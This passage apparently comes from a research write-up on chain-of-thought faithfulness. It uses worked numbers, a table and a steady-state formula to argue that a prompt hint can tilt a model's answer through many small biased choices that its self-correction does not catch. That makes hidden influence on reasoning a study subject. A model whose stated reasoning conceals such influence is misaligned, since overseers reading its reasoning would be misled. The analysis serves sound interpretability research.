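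The left side is the hint's total effect on the outcome. Without the hint, the inner sum would be zero at every step, so a step contributes only to the extent that the hint changes how often the model makes each choice. Even a decisive step adds nothing if the hint doesn't change its probabilities. Many minor steps can together add a lot if the hint shifts the probabilities at all of them.

Suppose a model makes 100 choices between facts that favour answer A and facts that favour answer B. It keeps a running tally and answers B if the tally ends above zero. One choice moves the tally up or down by 20 points, and the other 99 move it by 2 points each. Without a hint, each choice is equally likely to go either way, so the model answers B half the time. The large choice changes the chance of answering B by 69 percentage points, while a typical small one changes it by about 5. An importance ranking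 would put the large choice far ahead of the rest, and 100 rollouts per step would probably be too few to detect the effect of any other choice.

Now add a hint that raises the chance of favouring B from 50% to 55% at every choice:

| Choices that the hint affects | B wins |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Only the large choice | 53% |
| Only the 99 small choices | 74% |
| All of them | 76% |

A single choice dominates the ranking, but nearly all of the hint's effect in the same chain comes through the many small choices. The effects of these small choices mostly cancel out when the choices are random, but not when something pushes them all in the same direction.

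So the findings are compatible. The studies also use different material. Competition problems often depend on finding one key idea, while the multiple-choice questions in the hint experiment let a model weigh several facts. The findings would conflict if hints turned out to work mainly by influencing one or two decisive choices. Researchers could check this by measuring each sentence's advantage and the hint's effect on that sentence's probability in the same chains, then combining them as in the formula.

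### Why a steady push can survive correction

A hint also differs from an inserted error because it keeps acting. In the repair model, only 4.5% of the difference made by a single error is left after 50 steps. Suppose instead that something in the prompt raises the error rate from 1% to 2% at every step. The share of chains on track settles at

$$\frac{0.05}{0.02 + 0.05} \approx 71\%$$

instead of 83%, and it stays there however long the chain becomes. The model repairs errors at the same rate as before, but new ones keep replacing those it has fixed. The total depends on both the size of the push and how long each error lasts, so better correction reduces the effect without removing it.

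A push can also weaken correction. The word "Wait" was 30% rarer in the hinted chains. If the chance of recovery also fell by 30%, from 5% to 3.5%, the share of chains on track would settle at 78% even with no increase in errors. We don't know whether recovery is proportional to how often a model writes "Wait", so this calculation only illustrates a possible effect of the hint.

To correct its reasoning, a model also needs to see something that looks wrong. A false sum or an off-topic paragraph about the Civil War gives it a clear reason to stop. But a hint may only lead the model to recall one true fact instead of another, so no single sentence contains an error. Macar and colleagues found that a model continuing such reasoning without the hint did not immediately backtrack, which suggests that the bias was too subtle for it to notice.

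Changes to hidden states can also be isolated or continuous. Patching an activation at one position disturbs the model once, and the model may correct the effects before it answers. Amplifying or ablating a component at every token disturbs it continuously. A component could therefore seem unimportant when patched at one position and still have a large effect when changed at every token. If the model corrects isolated disturbances, an edit to one step should affect the answer less the earlier it comes, while the effect of a continuous edit should level off above zero.
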